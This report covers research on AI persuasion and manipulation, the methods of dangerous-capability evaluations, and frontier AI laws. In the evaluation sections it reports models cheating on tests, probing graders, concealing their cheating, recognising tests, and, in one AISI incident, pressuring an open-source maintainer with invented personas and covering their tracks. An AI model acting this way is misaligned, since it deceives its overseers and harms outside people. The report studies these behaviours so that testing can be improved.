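Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, honest or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by frightening them, inventing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

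Suppose a chatbot sells a pension plan to one customer by comparing the fees accurately and to another by falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight. A test that counts only sales would give both the same result, so testers who want to detect manipulation also have to read the conversations. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's judgement, from outcome harm, which is damage from what the person then does. A failed attempt at manipulation causes only process harm.

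Besides conversing well, the organisers of an influence campaign have to find an audience, set up accounts that look genuine and keep them running without getting caught. These other tasks mostly involve using tools, so a model could be excellent at debating but poor at running a campaign, or the reverse.

### How a trial measures persuasion

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is:

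effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

In an invented example, both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group rises 12 points to 52 while the control group rises 3 points to 43. The control group's rise is subtracted because people may change their answers just from thinking about the topic twice. The effect is therefore nine percentage points, which measures the average movement on the scale, not the share of people who moved. Everyone could have moved nine points, or 18 percent of people could have moved 50 points and the rest not at all.

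Researchers choose different controls, which makes results hard to compare. Some have the control group chat about a neutral topic, and others give it written arguments. Written arguments also persuade people, so the same model would show a smaller effect compared with written arguments than with a neutral chat.

Participants also give up nothing by reporting a new opinion in a rating, and that opinion may fade by the next day. In better trials, researchers contact participants again after weeks or months, or give them a chance to act on their new opinion, for instance by donating money.

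### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Nineteen models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

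The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased the effect.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
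| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The small gain from personal information is reassuring, because many people had feared that models would persuade by tailoring arguments to each voter. The fourth row is more worrying. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a participant's mind the most. With its help, a small open-weight model's persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Limits that large companies place on their own models would not stop someone from doing this.

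Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model and method had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

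False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four further experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI models with human persuaders. The 2025 experiments had no such comparison. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The topics in the first three experiments were ten British policy proposals, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

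The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, researched them for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople in the table were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in an earlier persuasion tournament. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

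| Persuader | Effect in percentage points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models' own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

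Forty-three of the debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

The AI lost its lead over the trained debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, the measured difference in persuasion between the AI and the debaters was zero, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.7 points either way. The number of factual claims the AI made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's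 claims that were inaccurate.

The AI's advantage thus seems to come largely from how much information it can supply in a short time. Debaters and canvassers usually speak rather than type, and the researchers had disabled pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. A human campaign that pasted in prepared answers might close some of the gap. The results also do not cover in-person conversations or persuaders whom the audience already trusts.

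Opinions are a poor guide to behaviour, so the last experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

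Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stayed the same, the ratio would be about 11 at the low end of that range and just over two at the high end.

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A conversation the day before an election would therefore have far more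 effect than one the previous spring, unless a campaign can keep the conversations going.

### Reach and attention

The participants in these trials had agreed to take part, and each heard only one side. Outside a paid study, people choose what they read and can ignore a stranger's message. During an election, a voter might hear from both parties or from neither.

Campaigns may gain more from finding willing listeners than from using a more persuasive model. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1 percent of them stay for a full conversation, and 5 percent of those change their vote. The campaign changes 500 votes. With a model that persuades one and a half times as well, it would change 750. With the original model, it would change 2,500 if 5 percent of the voters stayed.

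AI could still help persuaders reach more people, because it makes each conversation cheap. At the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £7. An AI writes about 1,800 words in a typical conversation, which would probably cost pennies. One operator could hold thousands of conversations at once, if platforms did not block the accounts and people wrote back. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, although labelling messages this way has not made them less persuasive in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

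Field evidence is scarce because it is unethical to secretly manipulate the public to see if it works. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds, without telling the members. A draft of the study claimed that the comments were several times as persuasive as human ones, but the researchers decided not to publish it after members protested. Even if published, the result would have applied only to people who had asked for counterarguments.

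### Influence operations that used AI

Reports of real operations suggest that few reached much of an audience. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had stopped five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models for work such as writing and translating posts. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity confined to one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that leads to a change in policy or to violence). None of the five scored above 2, and OpenAI did not find that using its models had meaningfully increased their audiences.

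In spring 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to manage more than 100 fake personas for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but no post went viral. This does not prove that the operation failed, because the operators seem to have wanted steady contact with users more than viral posts.

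AI may help propagandists mainly by letting them publish more. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI tools in 2023. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the change. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

These cases mostly involved articles and short posts, which are less persuasive than conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports that political campaigns and covert operations have since begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. One of the sources, a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, was published by Convos, the company it concerns, so it is not independent evidence that the conversations won votes.

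Published reports probably understate how much AI is used in influence operations. Developers can report only the operations they detect on their own services, and they can't detect operators who run open-weight models on their own computers. The reports also mostly measure views and replies, not whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### The dispute over persuasion as a severe risk

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model at the highest risk level would have been able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion by setting out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec, limiting the use of its products for political campaigning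 or lobbying, and investigating misuse.

OpenAI removed persuasion mainly because it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. A false rumour, for instance, usually spreads over days or weeks, and others can answer it. An unnamed safety researcher who defended the decision to Fortune (2025) added that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a weapons attack.

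Critics thought the change was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. In the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Investigating misuse also starts only after people have access to the model, so it can't replace a test before release.

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It agrees with OpenAI that such harm develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but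 it treats this as a reason to avoid very expensive security for the model's weights, not to stop testing.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the main systemic risks. The risk is that distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act is narrower because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

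The companies now disagree less about harmful manipulation than their main frameworks suggest. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes it in its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it as a dual-use capability.

The evidence so far supports OpenAI's doubts about severity, at least for mass campaigns. Effects shrink to about two points within months, and the known operations reached few people. But a government minister or a company's safety auditor could do great harm after being persuaded only once. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system might sway the people assigned to check it. No trial described here tests this, and 15 minutes with a paid volunteer is a poor test of how an AI system might influence an official it works beside for months.

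It seems better to keep testing models for persuasion, mainly because the tests are cheap. Paying 10,000 participants £12 an hour for half an hour each would cost £60,000, a small fraction of the $1.9 million spent on the Active Site laboratory trial. A company can run such a test without claiming that the danger is already severe.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind measures both whether a model changes people's minds and how often it uses manipulative methods. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

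About a third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as getting participants to favour the riskier of two funds. For half of this second group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the rest, they suggested no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

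Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. This let the researchers observe decisions that seemed real to participants without causing lasting harm.

In the policy studies, another model checked the conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. The second figure is closer to the tested model's own propensity to manipulate, though a hidden goal already encourages manipulation.

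The extra manipulation did not make the model measurably more persuasive about policy. With either set of instructions, the model changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but it did not significantly increase donations. The model in the Save the Children experiment did increase donations, perhaps because it argued for the donation itself rather than for a policy.

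Results on other topics differed. In the finance studies, the model influenced both opinions and investments. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing leanings. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests only how its model influences British voters on policy could easily miss a danger to Indian investors.

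Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective at influencing people than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model did not reach the alert threshold. The comparison with material made without generative AI is more relevant, because Google's baseline is a world without generative AI.

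These studies measure how well a model persuades when instructed to, but a campaigner also needs a model that agrees to help. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused on the most extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, even though the researchers did nothing to bypass its safeguards. Because it refused so rarely, Google DeepMind's finding that its risk was acceptable depended on the limits of its ability.

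## Running an evaluation whose result can be trusted

Developers rely on tests when they release a model because it seems to lack a dangerous capability, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. A careless test can miss an ability the model has or suggest one it lacks.

### The order of work

Once testers have settled on a threat model, a task and a threshold, they work through seven steps:

1. Choose the exact version of the model.
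2. Elicit its full ability on practice tasks.
3. Decide how many runs to do, then run the test.
4. Grade the results.
5. Read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did.
6. Calculate how uncertain the result is.
7. Record the conditions.

Developers may keep training a model until shortly before its release, so a result for an early version may not hold for the final one. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received both the final version and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning.

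Testers should use separate practice tasks for elicitation. If they adjust their prompts until the model passes the real tasks, the score partly reflects what they know about the answers. They also need to read the transcripts before publishing a success rate, since an apparent failure may have been caused by a crashed server.

The record should cover the harness, the token limit, the number of attempts, the safeguards and anything that went wrong. AISI's report on the Zero Energy range is a good example because, as Help Net Security noted, much of it consists of caveats.

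### Elicitation and findings of "not capable"

A success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), but a failure may only mean that the testers did a poor job of eliciting that ability.

Testers usually start elicitation by sorting failed practice runs by cause. If the agent ran out of tokens, they raise the limit. If it misread a tool's output, they rewrite the tool, and if it gave up early, they tell it to keep going. They repeat this until several rounds in a row bring little improvement. They have to do it separately for each model, because a change that helps one can hurt another, as prompts to keep going did on ExploitBench. If attackers could obtain the weights, testers should also try training the model briefly on similar tasks.

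An invented example shows how much poor elicitation weakens a negative result. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its model has some capability, and the test never detects a capability that is absent. If m is the chance that the test misses a real capability, then after a failure:

chance that the model has it anyway = 0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model has a dangerous capability, and a test then finds no sign of it. If the test is thorough and misses only one real capability in ten, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If the test is hasty and misses six in ten, the chance falls only to about 38 percent. A company could describe both results as "no evidence of the capability".

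Nobody knows m for a real test, but testers can roughly estimate it by practising on models that other researchers have trained to hide an ability. In December 2025, AISI published an exercise of this kind that compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. Testers can also leave a safety margin. If earlier models gained 15 percentage points after release as users found better techniques, a score five points below the threshold is not reassuring.

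### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A test that allows only one attempt would measure the same model's success rate as 30 percent.

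The formula needs a success rate for each task, and using an average over many tasks instead can give a wrong result. A model that averages 30 percent might have a 30 percent chance on every task, or it might always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the other seven. In the second case, the model still solves only 30 percent of the tasks when given ten attempts at each. Testers should therefore run each task several times and publish the results for each task.

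Repeated attempts also help less when failures have serious consequences. If each failed break-in carried a 20 percent chance that the attacker would be caught and stopped, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 97 to 68 percent. A failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks of work and scarce material. The success rate for a single attempt is a better guide to such cases, while the rate over many attempts is more relevant when an attacker can work on a private copy of a program and tell when an exploit works.

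### How much a few runs can show

Long agent tasks are slow and expensive, so testers often run them only ten or twelve times. A 95 percent confidence interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with the result. The exact version of the interval excludes low rates that would produce the observed number of successes or more less than 2.5 percent of the time, and high rates that would produce that number or fewer less than 2.5 percent of the time.

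| Result | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

Three successes in ten runs could thus come from a model that usually fails or from one that succeeds about two times in three. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy, the lower limit is the rate at which 12 successes in a row would happen 2.5 percent of the time, since 0.74^12 is about 0.025. (The figure of 78 percent given earlier for this result puts the whole 5 percent at the lower end.)

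When a model never succeeds, the upper limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly:

upper limit = 3 / n

If a model has no successes in 30 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 runs without a success. This uncertainty matters most for rare behaviour, such as a model carrying out attacks it was not instructed to carry out, because a company may run the model millions of times after release.

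Comparisons between models need even more runs. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished three. If both models had a true success rate of 45 percent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 26 percent of such comparisons. More runs are often affordable. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per run on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost around $43,000.

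Testers can also use their runs more efficiently. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tasks whose estimates are still uncertain and stops running those whose estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers have to set the stopping rule before the runs begin, because stopping as soon as they like the result will bias the estimate.

These calculations don't account for the choice of tasks. Testers would learn a great deal about one network from a thousand runs on it, but little about other networks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* similarly argues that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how far a capability carries over to another setting.

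### Leaks, faulty graders and refusals

Models train on large amounts of public text, which may include a published test and its answers. One sign of this is a much higher score on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. Another is a correct answer to a question even after testers have removed information needed to answer it.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US government's testing centre. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes.

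Graders make errors in both directions. Suppose an automated grader wrongly accepts a share a of the failures and wrongly rejects a share r of the successes. If the true success rate is p, then:

measured rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If both error rates are 5 percent, a model with a true rate of 10 percent would score 14 percent, and a model that never succeeded would still score 5 percent. False acceptances do the most damage when real successes are rare, because there are so many failures to misjudge. Testers can estimate a and r by having people regrade a random sample of passes and failures, then correct the score:

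p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

Refusals lead testers to underestimate a model's ability. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, answers 45 correctly and gets 15 wrong, it scores 45 percent when refusals count as errors and 75 percent when they are left out. Its real ability could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Testing a version with its safeguards off mostly removes the problem, but testers still have to look for vague answers that amount to a polite refusal.

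### Cheating

Agents can also get the right answer by a method the task forbids. In July 2026, AISI published a study in which five models each did 475 runs on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8 percent (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1 percent (GPT-5.4). These are lower bounds, since the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases.

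Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models' methods of cheating included looking up answers online, probing the evaluation software and attacking systems unrelated to the task. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and AISI thought that training affected cheating more than ability did. When asked afterwards, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the cheating, so testers have to check the models' actions.

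For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cyber tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 37 percent of all passes and about 15 percent of all runs. The second figure is the better comparison with an earlier audit by NIST, which found cheating in only 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, the set of hacking-competition tasks.

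Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. A stricter version of the prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when told not to. Each model apparently attempted each task only once per prompt, so the results for individual models are uncertain. Clear rules are still worth including because they reduce cheating and disputes about what counts as cheating.

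### How the grading rule changed METR's estimate

METR had to decide how to treat cheating when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon (the length of task the model completes half the time). METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it.

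The table sets METR's estimates beside an invented model that attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented success rate | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 5 (60%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours | – |

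METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable, but it gives a model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success is worse in a test of software work, because a real project has no hidden answer to extract. In a cyber test, breaking into the grading software does at least show some hacking skill. When METR left the cheating runs out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

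The longest estimate, 270 hours, is also an extrapolation far beyond the test's range. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That may well be right, but the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own figures. Publishing all three estimates was the best choice available, because a reader who saw only one would not have known how much depended on the rule.

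### Models that recognise a test

Some models notice that they are being evaluated and mention it in their reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that this could make safety tests less reliable. A model might deliberately underperform, or behave better than usual because it expects to be watched. It might also take more liberties because it believes that nothing in the simulation is real.

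The clues can be hard to remove. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

Testers can make tasks more realistic and compare how a model behaves in obviously artificial and lifelike versions of the same task. A large difference suggests that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Finding no difference is weaker evidence of the opposite, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that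 outsiders could not tell whether this had happened just by testing the finished model, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Keeping the test environment secure

A test of hacking ability gives a capable agent a reason to attack and the tools to do it. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the agent can harm people outside it. The agent can also spoil the result by finding answers or leaving help for later runs. All of this happened, or nearly happened, at AISI in July 2026.

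AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came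 from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

AISI had deliberately opened the route to the internet, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI reported that its model's actions were not needed to complete the range. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

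Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 percent, included an unsanctioned action, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A confidence interval that assumes independent runs would therefore be too narrow.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work now that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. In its incident report, AISI had promised monitoring that could block an action as it happened, and checks that the intended solution to each task works.

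Checking that a task can be solved is a simple precaution that also improves the measurement. In AISI's cheating study, a model given an accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an outside service and tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. Restricting internet access makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can go online, and an agent without access may look weaker than it is. Testers can partly make up for this by copying the necessary tools and documents into the sandbox beforehand.

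### Who should run the test

Developers, outside evaluators and government bodies each have a different weakness as testers.

| | Developer | Contractor or independent organisation | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every version, and the training records | Whatever the developer provides | Whatever the developer provides, plus secret information about threats |
| Independence | Low: a bad result can delay its own product | Medium: needs the developer's cooperation | Higher: has no product to sell, but may face political pressure |
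| Secrecy | Chooses what to publish | May need the developer's approval | May withhold results for security reasons |

A developer has to test its own models because nobody else can do so throughout training. It also has the strongest reason to stop testing once the results are acceptable.

Outside evaluators reduce that problem but do not remove it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR reported that the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on such information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Contractors can also add security risks. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation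 runs and traced its models' three break-ins to misconfigured third-party environments.

Governments can test for threats that they are unwilling to describe in public, which UK AISI cited in 2024 as one advantage of state evaluators. Developers have sometimes given government evaluators unusually good access. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and OpenAI said its work with the British and American institutes had strengthened its protection against biological misuse.

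However, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September 2026. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US authorities had tested them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A government tester that depends on companies' goodwill for access may be reluctant to publish a harsh result.

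Wider access would make outside tests more thorough, but it would also give more people a chance to leak or steal a dangerous model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts to develop a matrix of access types and their risks. It would be sensible for developers to run the full set of tests and for outsiders to repeat the few that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The outsiders should be free to publish their conclusions, even if they have to leave out technical details. Government bodies need outside checks as well, and AISI planned to have METR review its July incident.

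### Judging a published result

Few published results include answers to all the questions below, and a missing answer does not prove that the test was bad. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs more of these answers than a claim that it has it.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which version did the testers use, and with which safeguards? | Only a product name |
| What tools, budget and number of attempts did the model have? | Many runs ended at the token limit |
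| How many tasks and runs are behind the score? | A percentage without a count or an interval |
| Could the model have seen or looked up the answers? | An old public test, or open internet access |
| Who or what graded the results? | An AI grader with no human check |
| How did the testers count cheating and refusals? | No sign that anyone read the transcripts |
| When did the testers set the threshold? | It first appears alongside the score |
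| Who could block or change the report? | No statement about access or review |
| Does the conclusion go further than the evidence? | "Cannot" in place of "did not in these tests" |

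## Reporting the results under current rules

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a particular test for dangerous capabilities. California requires the largest developers to write a testing policy, follow it and publish a summary of what they find. New York will require much the same from 2027, and Illinois will do so in full from 2028. The European Union directly requires testing, while the US federal government only invites companies to submit models for cyber tests.

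### The rules compared

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The New York column below follows the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, including the amendments. The governor signed these in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois column follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. The penalties in that column and the starting dates of the law and its audits come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

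| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; testing policy and audits from 2028 | In force; the Code is voluntary | In effect; voluntary |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software exploitation | Only attacks without human oversight | As California | As California | Yes | Yes |
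| Influence over events | Only serious crimes without human oversight | As California | As California | Yes, including harmful manipulation | No |
| Self-replication | Only as a way of evading control | As California | As California | Yes, under loss of control | No |
| Developers with full duties | Over 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | As California | As California | Makers of models with systemic risk, normally over 10^25 operations | None |
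| Is testing required? | As far as the company's own policy provides | As California | As California, with a yearly audit | Yes | No |
| Who receives the results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The EU's AI Office | Federal agencies |
| When | By release | By release | By release | By release | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code | None |
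| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### The danger as the states define it

The three states define catastrophic risk the same way. It is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight", or by evading the control of its developer or user.

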